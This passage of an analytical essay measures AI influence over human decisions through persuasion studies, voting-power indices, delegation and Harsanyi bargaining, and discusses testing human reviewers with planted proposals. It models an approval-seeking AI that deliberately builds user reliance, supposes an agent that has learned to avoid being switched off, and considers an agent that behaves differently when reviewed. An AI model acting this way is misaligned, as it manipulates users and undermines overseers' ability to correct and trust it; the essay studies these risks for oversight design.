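| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false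 (a correlation of 0.05). The participants were therefore closer to the board that follows any advice, though they were paid to take a survey and may have had less reason to check claims than board members would.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report a figure that is closer to the possibility influence index than the 13-point shift on a rating scale, which is not a following rate. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, so 48 per cent probably overstates the AI's influence.

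The effect also extended to behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. This fading matters less for a board that votes the day after reading its briefing than for an election months away. An AI adviser that people consult every week can also renew its effect.

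### Reliance that grows with use

The following rate may rise as people get used to an adviser. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who acts on an AI system's advice in a share ε of rounds and otherwise does what they would have done without it. Each message can change that share:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how much each message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions but after a year follows every turn and could not find the route alone. If η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, 51 messages raise ε from 0 to 0.4.

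An AI system that maximises users' approval can have a reason to send such messages. In each round of the model, it gives either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Suppose building reliance costs 0.1 in approval now. It also raises ε by 0.01, and each unit of ε adds one unit of approval in every later round, because people who rely on the system question it less. If the system discounts the future by 5 per cent per round and its memory is wiped after τ rounds, the first such message brings a later gain of

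0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(τ−1))

This is 0.097 for a 15-round session and 0.102 for a 16-round one, so the best policy builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones. Without any wiping, the policy keeps building reliance for 64 messages, until ε reaches 0.47. If all five board members followed an adviser at that rate, the board's decision would match the adviser's advice about 88 per cent of the time.

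A safety check that measures ε only once, before deployment, gives no protection, because later conversations change ε. Oberman finds that two other safeguards help. A fixed cap on ε limits how far any advice from the system can reduce what the person can still guarantee. Regular memory resets remove the reason to build reliance if the sessions are short enough, but they do not limit how fast reliance can grow within a session. With η at 0.1, reliance could rise from 0 to 0.77 within 15 rounds. Neither safeguard reverses decisions people have already made on the system's advice.

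The model covers how advice steers people's choices but leaves out most of the ways it informs them. For example, it excludes the case of a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and then picks a third route. It also leaves out the loss of skills through disuse. The numbers are illustrative, so the change at 16 rounds doesn't show how long a real session can safely last.

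Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower question using data on actual use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. One of Anthropic's models rated the conversations, and over 95 per cent of its ratings in a validation set were within one severity level of a human's.

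| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Under 1% |

Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the data covers only one company's product.

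These percentages measure disempowerment or the potential for it, which Sharma and colleagues distinguish from deference, so they don't show how often people follow advice. The ratings of potential do include people who hand over many value-laden decisions, even if the advice is good. But someone who followed accurate advice on every technical question would not count towards any of these figures, even though the adviser's influence index would be 1. An adviser can therefore have a large influence over what people do even when rates of distortion are low.

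They also found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that approval can reward reliance, although the ratings concern distortion rather than reliance. Such conversations appeared to become more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear because the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

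### Screening as a veto

Suppose an AI system decides which proposals reach the board. A motion then passes only if the system lets it through and at least three of the five humans vote for it, so the system is a sixth player with a veto. If the six players are put in a random order, the system is pivotal when at least three humans come before it, which happens in three of its six possible positions. Its Shapley–Shubik index is therefore one half, and each human's is one tenth.

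If an override lets any four humans pass a proposal that the system rejected, any four of the six players can win, so the system has no more power than one human.

| Measure | No screener | AI veto | AI veto that four humans can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, AI system | – | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Shapley–Shubik, each human | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/6 |
| Absolute Banzhaf, AI system | – | 0.50 | 0.31 |
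| Absolute Banzhaf, each human | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Chance that a random motion passes | 50% | 25% | 34% |

The original Hoede–Bakker index would give the screener zero. It assumes that reversing everyone's inclination reverses the decision, so it counts only cases in which the player is inclined to say yes. When the screener says yes, motions pass and fail equally often, and the two cancel out. The generalised index also counts the cases in which the screener says no, when every motion fails, and gives 0.5.

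The veto model describes a system that only accepts or rejects. Moon and Boudreaux's term "AI agenda control" covers more than that, and a screener that can arrange or write the options may have far more power than one half. Suppose the board must choose among A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose also that the AI system picks two options for a first vote, and the winner then faces the third. If members vote for what they prefer, the third option always wins, so the system can choose the result without rejecting anything.

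Writing the proposal can also give more power than a veto. Suppose the five members want budgets of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 million dollars, and the budget stays at 2 million if they reject the proposal. Each member votes for any budget closer to their preferred figure than 2 million is. The members who want 6, 7 and 8 million would therefore all accept a budget just under 10 million. A system instructed to maximise spending could propose that budget and have it pass, even though it is larger than any member wants. If members could amend the proposal, the majority would reduce it to 6 million.

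Ranking matters most when there are too many options to read. If an AI system shortlists 10 of 1,000 job applicants, the humans can hire only from those ten. They still make every final decision, so a record of those decisions will not show the system's influence. An auditor would need a log of everything the system received, and could ask people to review a random sample of what it rejected. A right to override is of little use to members who never learn that a proposal existed.

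### Chains of command

When AI agents give and receive orders, an analyst needs to trace influence through several people. Xingwei Hu and Lloyd Shapley devised a measure for this in 2003, the *authority distribution*. As Grabisch and Rusinowska explain, it starts with a simple game for each person's actions. The winning coalitions in a person's game are the groups that can determine what that person does. A *boss set* is a group the person must obey, and an *approval set* is a group whose consent allows the person to act if they wish.

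The analyst computes everyone's Shapley–Shubik index in each game. The index of player k in j's game becomes the entry P(j, k) of a table P. The authority distribution π then satisfies

πₖ = Σⱼ πⱼP(j, k)

A person's authority is the sum of their power over each player, including themselves, weighted by that player's own authority, so power over people who have no authority adds nothing to it.

Suppose a human executive directs an AI agent, which directs a human employee.

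| Arrangement | Executive | AI agent | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive decides freely, the agent obeys the executive, and the employee obeys the agent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the executive needs the agent's approval | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The executive needs the agent's approval, but the agent no longer has to obey anyone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the agent has no authority, however many orders it issues, because the executive determines all of them. When the executive needs the agent's approval, each has half the power over the executive's decisions. The executive still has all the power over the agent's decisions, so it has twice the agent's authority.

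The bottom row is hard to accept as a measure of control, since the executive can still refuse to act. Milchtaich, Peretz and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Authority Measure for Opinion Dynamics*, prove that only the smallest group whose members are unaffected by outsiders has any authority under this measure, and here that group is the agent alone. The index for the executive's own game, which is one half each, is a better measure of who can block the executive's decisions.

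Milchtaich and colleagues extend the measure from commands to opinions and show that it is the only one that satisfies three axioms. Under one axiom, a person's authority depends only on their influence over others, weighted by those others' authority. If everyone adopts the majority view among their contacts, authority is proportional to the number of contacts. If the five board members discuss motions only with an AI adviser, and the adviser adopts their majority view, the adviser has half of the total authority. If the members also discuss motions with one another, its share is one sixth.

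The measure cannot compare the authority of people in two groups that do not influence each other at all, and Milchtaich and colleagues see no meaningful way to do so. It therefore cannot compare a company run by humans with one run by AI agents if neither affects the other's decisions.

### Votes that members can pass on

In a *liquid democracy*, members can cast their own vote or delegate it to someone else, who can pass it on. Suppose three humans and an AI agent have one vote each, a motion needs three votes, and all three humans delegate to the agent. An ordinary index gives the agent all the power because the agent casts all four votes. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, argue that this neglects the delegators, who supply most of those votes. Their *delegative Banzhaf index* counts a delegated vote towards a coalition only if the coalition includes the delegator,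 the final voter and everyone in between.

| How the humans delegate | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each directly to the agent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to the agent | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The agent casts four votes under both arrangements, but in the chain it depends on human 3 for three of them, and its index falls by half. Human 1 has no power in the chain because any coalition that can use human 1's vote already has the three votes it needs.

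How much power the delegators keep depends on whether they can revoke their delegation and on what they can do afterwards. In the earlier example of a board of five humans, three members could delegate their votes to an AI system that has no vote of its own. The figures are absolute Banzhaf measures.

| What delegators can do before the vote | AI system | Each human who delegates | Each human who does not |
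|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw their vote, but not cast it themselves | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Withdraw their vote and cast it themselves | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the middle row, nothing passes without the AI system, since the other two humans have only two votes. The system is in the same position as a screener with a veto. In the bottom row, any three humans can pass a motion whatever the system does.

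The bottom row assumes that the humans follow every motion closely enough to know when to step in. If each delegator steps in on only one motion in ten, at random, and the humans vote at random whenever they vote themselves, reversing the system's vote changes the chance of passage by 0.92. If they step in on half of all motions, the figure is 0.55. The AI's influence therefore depends heavily on how often people use their right to revoke. It also depends on how often they are allowed to use it. If members can revoke a delegation only once a year, the system has full control of every vote in between.

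All these figures start from known delegations. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) defines a measure for use before anyone has delegated, which suits an organisation deciding whether to allow AI delegates. Each voter independently delegates with some probability, to someone chosen at random from those they are allowed to pick, and otherwise votes yes or no at random. A voter's score is the probability that their vote would change the result, and it equals the absolute Banzhaf measure if nobody can delegate. If five humans can delegate only to one AI system with no vote of its own, and each does so with probability 0.4, the system scores 0.67. This score matches the advice example because handing over a vote and always obeying advice have the same effect on the result. If each human is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or delegate, the system scores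 0.58.

Evidence suggests that people do not choose human delegates mainly for shared views. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) studied LiquidFeedback, an online system that Germany's Pirate Party used to survey its members. Their data covers 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations from 2010 to 2013. Before delegating, people had voted the same way as their future delegate 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for random pairs.

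A few delegates in the Pirate Party collected large numbers of votes. Kling and colleagues found that these "super-voters" had considerable theoretical power but often voted with the majority and did not fully use their ability to change results. They describe this as using power wisely. This is less reassuring about AI delegates, because a software update could change how thousands of them vote at once. Party members could revoke a delegation at any time, and the platform published every vote, so they could check how their delegates had voted.

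## Harsanyi's measures: what power costs and what refusal costs

People who hand their votes or their work to an AI system can take them back only if they can bear the cost of acting without it. Voting indices leave that cost out. An organisation that has lost the staff it would need to reject an AI provider's terms in practice may keep every formal right to reject them, so its index stays the same. In two 1962 papers, the economist John Harsanyi proposed measures of power that include the cost of refusal, starting from Dahl's definition of power over persons.

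### Dahl's measure

Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, writes the amount of A's power over B as

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance unchanged, but if Dahl threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. A full description also includes the *base* of the power (the right to fail a student), the *means* (the threat) and the *scope* (the behaviour it affects, here holiday reading).

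A's action has to come before B's response, and there has to be some connection between them. Dahl describes a company president whose new policies always win immediate compliance, but the head of sales turns out to have suggested them all. An AI system that drafts an executive's decisions could be in the same position as the head of sales, and only a record of who proposed what, and when, would reveal it.

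M can rank two people only if they affect comparable behaviour in comparable people. Dahl can get ten students to attend a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying. He sees no valid way to say who has more power. He and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by comparing how often the Senate passed measures each senator had voted for with how often it passed measures that senator had voted against, between 1946 and 1954. Only three of the 34 ranked high on both foreign policy and taxes, so a single score for each senator would have hidden differences between the two areas.

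The researchers had no record of what senators did before a vote, so they used the votes instead. This creates what Dahl calls "the problem of the chameleon", in which a senator who takes no position and votes with the expected majority will look powerful.

### Costs, strength and schedules

Suppose another teacher gets the same 0.98 by paying each student 500 dollars to read the book. M is the same for both teachers, although the first spends almost nothing. *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (Harsanyi, 1962) argues that an adequate measure must also include both parties' opportunity costs, meaning what each gives up by acting as it does. The *cost* of A's power over B is what A gives up to acquire or use it, and the *strength* of that power is what B would lose by not complying.

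In *Power and Social Exchange*, Baldwin illustrates the choice of means with a customer who wants a shopkeeper to sell a loaf of bread. The customer could pull out a gun, beg, offer a million dollars or pay the marked price. Each approach has some chance of success and some cost, and paying the marked price probably balances them best. Baldwin also argues that it is unhelpful to define power as getting people to act against their will. Few professors would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse a million. People's willingness depends on what they are offered or threatened with, and the person exercising power controls that.

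Costs matter when comparing AI systems with humans because an AI system may influence each person less but reach many more people for the same money. Suppose a human lobbyist raises an official's chance of supporting a proposal from 0.2 to 0.5 and has time for 10 officials a month. An AI system with the same budget raises it only from 0.2 to 0.3 but contacts 1,000 officials a month. M is 0.3 for the lobbyist and 0.1 for the AI system, but the lobbyist gains an average of 3 supporters a month and the AI system gains 100.

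Strength shows how secure the power is. Suppose a tax office and an ambulance service would each be certain to sign a new contract if their AI provider demanded it, and neither would sign otherwise, so M is 1 in both cases. Suppose also that refusing would leave the tax office 5 worse off than signing, and the ambulance service 40 worse off. If a rival then made each of them an offer worth 10, the tax office would refuse the provider's demand, but the ambulance service would still sign.

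Cost and effect also vary together. Suppose an AI provider wants a public agency to accept automatic updates and can offer a discount.

| Discount offered | Chance that the agency accepts | Amount of power, M | Average cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36 |

Each row describes the provider's power *at a point*, and the whole table is a *schedule* that relates cost to effect. Baldwin credits Talcott Parsons and Neil Smelser with observing that the logic of supply and demand schedules applies to all social interaction. An analyst who sees only that the provider offered 10 will report an M of 0.3 and miss that it could have reached 0.7 by spending more. Two providers with the same M can also have very different schedules, if one has to offer 20 to reach it and the other only 2.

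A promise costs A something when it succeeds, because A must then deliver, while a threat costs A something when it fails and A carries it out. If each works nine times in ten and would cost 40 to fulfil, the promise costs 36 on average and the threat 4. A powerful provider that relies on threats may therefore spend very little on influence.

### When each side can press the other

A provider can withdraw its service, but the agency can also stop paying. Harsanyi used game theory to develop a different measure of strength for situations where both sides can apply pressure.

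The standard tool is the *Nash bargaining solution*. Each party has a *utility*, a number for how much it values an outcome, and a *disagreement payoff*, the utility it gets if the talks fail. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Harsanyi had shown in 1956 that an older theory of wage negotiations by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen leads to the same settlement. In that theory, the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession.

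This solution can connect strength with Dahl's amount of power. Suppose A wants B to do something that is worth a to A and costs B an amount b. Without an agreement, B does it with probability p₀, and the dispute costs A an amount u and B an amount t. If they agree on a probability p, then compared with a dispute

A gains (p − p₀)a + u

B gains t − (p − p₀)b

The product of these gains is largest when

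p − p₀ = ½(t/b − u/a)

The left side is M, the change in the probability that B complies. The ratio t/b compares what B would lose in a dispute with what B would lose by complying, and u/a compares what A would lose in a dispute with what A stands to win. A gets its way more often when a dispute would hurt B more than A, relative to what each has at stake.

Suppose an AI provider repeatedly asks an agency for access to citizens' records. Access is worth 50 to the provider and costs the agency 50, and a dispute would cost the provider 10 and the agency 40. The formula gives ½(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.3. If the agency would have granted one request in ten anyway, it now grants four in ten. If it could reduce its own cost of a dispute to 10, the provider's pressure would have no effect. (The formula applies only when the resulting p is between 0 and 1.)

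### An agency that cannot do without its AI service

Suppose a public agency and an AI service provider can produce a gain of 100 by working together and must agree how to divide it. At first the agency has staff who can do the work, so either side can walk away and be no worse off than before. Both disagreement payoffs are 0, and the Nash solution gives each side 50.

Some years later the staff have left. If the agency refuses the provider's terms, it will lose 40 while it rebuilds its own capacity. If the provider gets x, the agency gets 100 − x, and the product of their gains is

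x × (100 − x + 40)

This is largest at x = 70, so the provider gets 70 and the agency gets 30. Each side is then 70 better off than if the talks had failed.

Zeuthen's reasoning shows how the talks might reach this outcome. Suppose the provider demands 80 and the agency offers an even split. By holding out, the provider could get 80 instead of 50, but a breakdown would leave it with 0, so it should accept a risk of breakdown of up to 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. The agency could get 50 instead of 20, but a breakdown would leave it with −40, so it should accept a risk of at most 30/90, or 33 per cent. The agency is less willing to risk a breakdown, so it concedes. When it still had its staff, it would have accepted a risk of up to 60 per cent, and the provider would have had to concede.

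The provider's share is (100 + the agency's loss from a breakdown − the provider's loss from a breakdown) / 2.

| Agency's loss if talks fail | Provider's loss if talks fail | Provider gets | Agency gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 120 | 0 | 110 | −10 |

In the last row, the agency ends up worse off than if it had never used the service, but it still signs because refusing would be far worse.

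No one's vote changes from row to row. If the agency's nine-member board approves contracts by majority, each member's Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf scores are the same before and after the staff leave. Riker left Harsanyi's opportunity costs out of his comparison of definitions because he thought they did not affect the basic theory, but here they shift 20 per cent of the gain from one side to the other.

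The table also shows the value of keeping a fallback. If the agency retains enough staff to reduce its loss from 40 to 10, its share rises from 30 to 45, so it should be willing to pay up to 15 for those staff even if they never have to take over. An efficiency review that counted only the work they did would recommend dismissing them. That would save money without reducing the joint gain of 100, but 15 of the agency's share would go to the provider.

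### Estimating the cost of refusal

To use this model, an analyst has to estimate the monthly cost of being without the service, the time needed to restore human work and the price of alternatives. If the agency would lose 5 a month in delays and temporary wages, and would need eight months to recruit and train staff, refusal costs 40. Suppose a rival provider could take over after two months for a setup fee of 6, and would then charge enough to leave the agency no better off than with its own staff. Refusal now costs 16, and the current provider's share falls from 70 to 58. The agency's bargaining position depends on its cheapest fallback, so an analyst who looks only at the cost of rebuilding the old department will overstate the agency's dependence on the provider.

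The estimate also needs to specify how long the agency would go without the service, because an agency may cope easily for a weekend but not for a year. The notice period in the contract also affects the cost, because an agency with twelve months' notice can hire people before the service ends.

A planned interruption gives more direct evidence than a survey of managers. The agency could switch the service off in one office for a week and count the cases that staff complete without it. Multiplying that week's loss by the number of weeks could give too low a figure, because staff may be able to postpone difficult cases for a week but not for eight months. Past outages, staff turnover and bids from other suppliers provide further evidence. If the estimates range from 20 to 60, the analyst should report that the provider's share is between 60 and 80.

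The calculation should also include the provider's losses. A small company that gets most of its revenue from one agency may need the contract as badly as the agency needs the service. Counting only the agency's dependence would then exaggerate the provider's power.

The two sides' beliefs can matter more than the true figures. If the provider thinks the agency needs eight months to recover when the agency needs only two, the provider may demand too much and cause a breakdown that neither side wants. An agency therefore has a reason to publish its trial results if its fallback is good and to keep them private if its fallback is poor.

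### More than two parties

Rausser and Swinnen (2011), in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, credit Harsanyi with introducing mathematical reasoning into the theory of social power, but Dahl's formula and the Shapley–Shubik index are both older. Rausser and Swinnen also point out that Nash's original model covers only two parties, while policy negotiations usually involve more, which allows the parties to form coalitions.

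In *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations*, Harsanyi (1962) extends his measures to groups in which everyone has some power over everyone else. The *amount* of a person's power is now the probability that they can get the group to adopt joint policies that match their preferences. Its *strength* is how strong an incentive they can give others to agree and, more generally, their bargaining position. Harsanyi defines strength using his own bargaining model for any number of players, and describes the result as a generalisation of the Shapley–Shubik measure.

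The Shapley value gives each player the average of what it adds when the players arrive in random order. In the agency example, if the agency arrives first, it is alone and its position is worth −40. If it arrives second, it raises the total from 0 to 100. The average of −40 and 100 is 30, the same share as in the Nash solution. When a coalition's worth can only be 1 for winning or 0 for losing, this average is the Shapley–Shubik index. The index covers the special case in which players compete for a fixed prize and losers are no worse off apart from missing it.

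This method can also measure the effect of competition among providers. Suppose the agency could produce the gain of 100 with either the first provider or a second one.

| | Agency | Each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, refusal costs the agency nothing | 50 | 50 |
| One provider, refusal costs the agency 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Two providers, refusal costs the agency nothing | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| Two providers, refusal costs the agency 40 | 53.3 | 23.3 |

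Adding a competing provider raises the dependent agency's share from 30 to 53.3, even though the agency still cannot do the work itself. This holds only if the two providers are independent. If both resell one company's model, that company can stop both services, and the agency's share may fall back to 30.

Unequal costs of refusal can matter even when votes are equal. Suppose the agency and two providers sit on a committee that divides a budget of 100, and any two can decide, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of one third. If the agency would also lose 30 whenever the other two leave it out, its Shapley value falls from 33.3 to 23.3, and each provider's rises to 38.3.

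*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* notes that later work by Gul (1989) and by Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) derived the Shapley value from models in which players make no binding agreements in advance. It treats these results as indirect support for the Shapley–Shubik index too. These derivations make the index easier to defend as a measure of bargaining power, though not of influence.

The cost of refusal can also depend on what other people do. Basu (1986) examines power that works through "triadic" relationships, in which dealings between two people affect, and depend on, their dealings with others. He shows that such power can arise even if everyone is selfish, as economists usually assume. Suppose ten agencies exchange records through one AI service. An agency that leaves alone loses 40 because it can no longer exchange records with the other nine. If all ten left together, they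 could set up a replacement at a cost of 5 each. When the agencies negotiate separately, each gets 30 out of a total gain of 100. When they negotiate as one party, they face a joint loss of 50 on a total gain of 1,000, so the provider gets 525 and each agency gets 47.5. An analyst who adds up ten separate estimates of dependence would miss what the agencies could gain by negotiating together.

Harsanyi's amount of power is easy to overstate when people want the same things. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses the argument that people who get what they want without trying may be lucky rather than powerful. If an agency and its AI provider agree on nine policies in ten, the agency will usually see its preferred policy adopted even if it has no influence. The analyst should therefore measure the agency's amount of power on the policies where the two disagree. In the earlier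 example, suppose the provider and the agency want opposite policies, each worth 100 to the side that favours it, and that in a breakdown the agency would lose 40 and the provider nothing. The Nash solution is then to adopt the provider's policy 70 per cent of the time.

### The agent or its owner

The examples so far have treated the company that runs the AI service as the bargaining party. Dahl would do the same, because he limits the actors in a power relation to people and human groupings such as offices and governments. His reason is practical, since relations among people are already enough to study. Under his definition, an AI agent could be part of the company's base of power or one of its means.

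This is usually right for a contract negotiation. If the agency cancels, the company loses the revenue, and the prospect of that loss makes it lower its price. But an AI agent negotiating for the company can reach a different agreement than the company would have. If the company tells its agent to secure at least 60 of the 100, and the agent places no value on anything above that, the Nash solution with the agent's objective gives the provider 60 and the agency 40, instead of 70 and 30. The company still receives the money, but the terms follow from the agent's instructions.

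It makes sense to treat the agent itself as the party only if it can reject terms without its owner's approval and would accept worse terms to avoid a loss of its own. An agent that had learned to avoid being switched off might meet both conditions. The agency would then have some power over the agent because it could switch the agent off, in addition to any power it had over the company. The company is still the party over any period in which it can rewrite the agent's objective.

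The model also requires each bargaining party to have a utility function, which roughly means that its choices must be consistent, including those that involve risk. An analyst could test an AI agent by repeatedly offering it the same choice, such as between a guaranteed payment of 50 and an even chance of 100, in different words. If its answers depend on the wording, no single utility function describes it. Human organisations can also fail this test, since an agency's director and board may want different things.

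Balzer (1992), in *Game Theory and Power Theory*, doubts that anyone can determine utilities in real life, and points out that game theory takes them as given and stable. He also suggests that the theory assumes players are roughly equal and independent. If one player depends heavily on another, the payoffs in the game may no longer represent that player's real utilities. This is a serious criticism of using the model to study dependence. Disagreement payoffs can represent inequality in what each side would lose, but not an agency so dependent that it never considers refusing, because the model assumes that both sides compare the agreement with a breakdown.

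### Comparing the two sides' utilities

The Nash solution does not require comparing one party's utility with another's, so it avoids the common objection that nobody can make that comparison. Tripling all the agency's utilities triples every product of gains, so the same agreement still has the largest product. The units also cancel in the formula for M, because t/b is a ratio of two of the agency's losses and u/a is a ratio of two of the provider's.

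Saying that the provider gets 70 and the agency gets 30 does require a common unit, here money, and assumes that each extra unit of money is worth the same to a party as the last. If the agency instead fears a breakdown so much that its utility is the square root of the amount by which its payoff exceeds −40, the solution gives the provider about 93 and the agency about 7. Refusal still costs the agency 40 in money, so a financial audit alone would not predict this division. A larger loss from refusal lowers the agency's share in both versions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

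### Threats that nobody carries out

If the agency signs, the provider never withdraws the service, and an observer may see no exercise of power. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) objects that Dahl's conditions require a positive action by the powerful party and so exclude influence through anticipated reactions. Suppose the agency drops a plan to audit its AI service because it expects the provider to object. The provider has done nothing, so M cannot measure its influence. Nagel proposes modifying Harsanyi's concept to allow directly for this kind of influence and for the manipulation of information.

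The bargaining model does allow for threats that are never carried out, since the agreement depends on payoffs that neither party ever receives. But the threats have to be credible. Rausser and Swinnen explain that Nash's original model takes the disagreement payoffs as fixed, and that his more general 1953 model lets the parties choose their threats. Suppose the provider could threaten to withhold the agency's records as well as the service. If it carried out this threat, the agency would lose 90 in total, and the provider would pay 30 in legal penalties. The provider's share would rise from 70 to 80, because the threat adds more to the agency's loss than to the provider's.

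But if the agency refused anyway, the provider would do better to hand over the records and avoid the penalties. The agency might therefore ignore the threat unless the provider had bound itself in advance, for example with a system that automatically locks the records when a contract ends. An analyst should check for such arrangements before assuming that the provider would never act against its own interest.

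Nagel also emphasises how weaker parties influence stronger ones, and identifies pitfalls in Harsanyi's treatment of costs. A problem can arise with the agency's share of 30, which one could describe either as the cost to the provider of its power over the agency or as the result of the agency's power over the provider. Counting it both ways would overstate the relation's cost to the provider.

### Power over what people want

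The hardest case for Harsanyi's measures is power that works by changing what people want. Lukes (2021) argues in *Power* that students of power should attend to its least observable aspects. Suppose that years of working with an AI service lead an agency's officials to prefer whatever it recommends. They will no longer disagree with its recommendations, so policy will be more likely to match their preferences, and the analyst may conclude that the agency has gained power.

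Baldwin gives a simpler example of influence without bargaining. If A secretly controls the temperature in B's room, A can get B to take off a sweater. Dahl's broad concept of power covers this case because B does something B would not otherwise have done, but a bargaining model does not, since B never receives a proposal to refuse.

Expectations can change in a similar way. Baldwin observes that hijackers' victims sometimes thank them for being allowed to live, because they had come to expect death. An agency that has grown used to the risk of losing its AI service may likewise see a costly renewal as a favour. The provider appears to be offering a reward if the analyst measures from the agency's current expectations, but to be profiting from the agency's lost independence if the analyst measures from when it still had its own staff. Both descriptions can fit the same contract, so the analyst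 should state the starting point.

One reply is to record officials' preferences before the agency adopts the service, then measure the amount of power against both the old preferences and the new ones. Suppose current policy matches the officials' present wishes on 90 per cent of issues but their earlier wishes on only 40 per cent. The 50-point gap does not prove manipulation, since the officials may have learned something, but it shows on which issues someone should ask them for their reasons and check whether those reasons hold up without the service's help.

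## Checking an index against behaviour and other measures of power

Suppose an AI agent proposes payments and a human must approve each one. Neither can make a payment without the other, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of one half and an absolute Banzhaf measure of one half. The agent has proposed 1,000 payments, and the human has approved them all. By both measures, the human has as much power as the agent, but the human's review has not changed the outcome of any payment.

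### Testing a human who always approves

An unbroken record of approvals could arise in at least three ways. The human may check every payment and find nothing wrong, the agent may avoid proposing anything the human would reject, or the human may approve everything without reading it. The approval rate does little to distinguish these cases. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad on average, a human who catches 90 per cent of bad proposals still has a 41 per cent chance of approving 1,000 in a row.

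An organisation can estimate how often a human catches an agent's bad proposals by planting some among the real ones. Someone other than the agent's operator writes them, the human does not know which they are, and the payment system stops them from taking effect. If the human approves all 20 planted proposals, one can be 95 per cent confident that the human catches fewer than 14 per cent of proposals like these. If the human rejects 15 of the 20, the estimated rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 51 to 91 per cent. The test also needs sound proposals for comparison, because a human who rejected three quarters of all proposals at random would also reject about 15 of the planted ones.

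The result applies only to the kinds of fault tested. A reviewer may notice a payment to an unknown account but miss an unfavourable clause in a contract. Finding out why a bad proposal got through also helps. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists three functions that control requires: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. A human who never opens the attached invoice fails at sensing, one who reads it but does not understand it fails at deciding, and one whose rejection arrives after the money has gone fails at intervening. Only a failure to intervene changes the list of winning coalitions.

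Planted proposals cannot show whether the agent is withholding bad proposals because it expects review. To test this, the organisation could run a copy of the agent in an isolated system, with and without a review step. If 50 proposals in 1,000 are bad without review and only one is bad with it, review prevents 49 bad proposals even if the human never rejects anything. This comparison assumes the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work. The effect might disappear once the agent learned that the human approves everything.

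The index therefore correctly describes what the approval rule allows the human to do, but it does not show that the human can tell when to do it. The record alone does not show that the human lacks influence. If the human catches none of the planted proposals and the agent behaves the same with and without review, the human's practical influence is close to zero, regardless of the index's value.

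### Rules and behaviour

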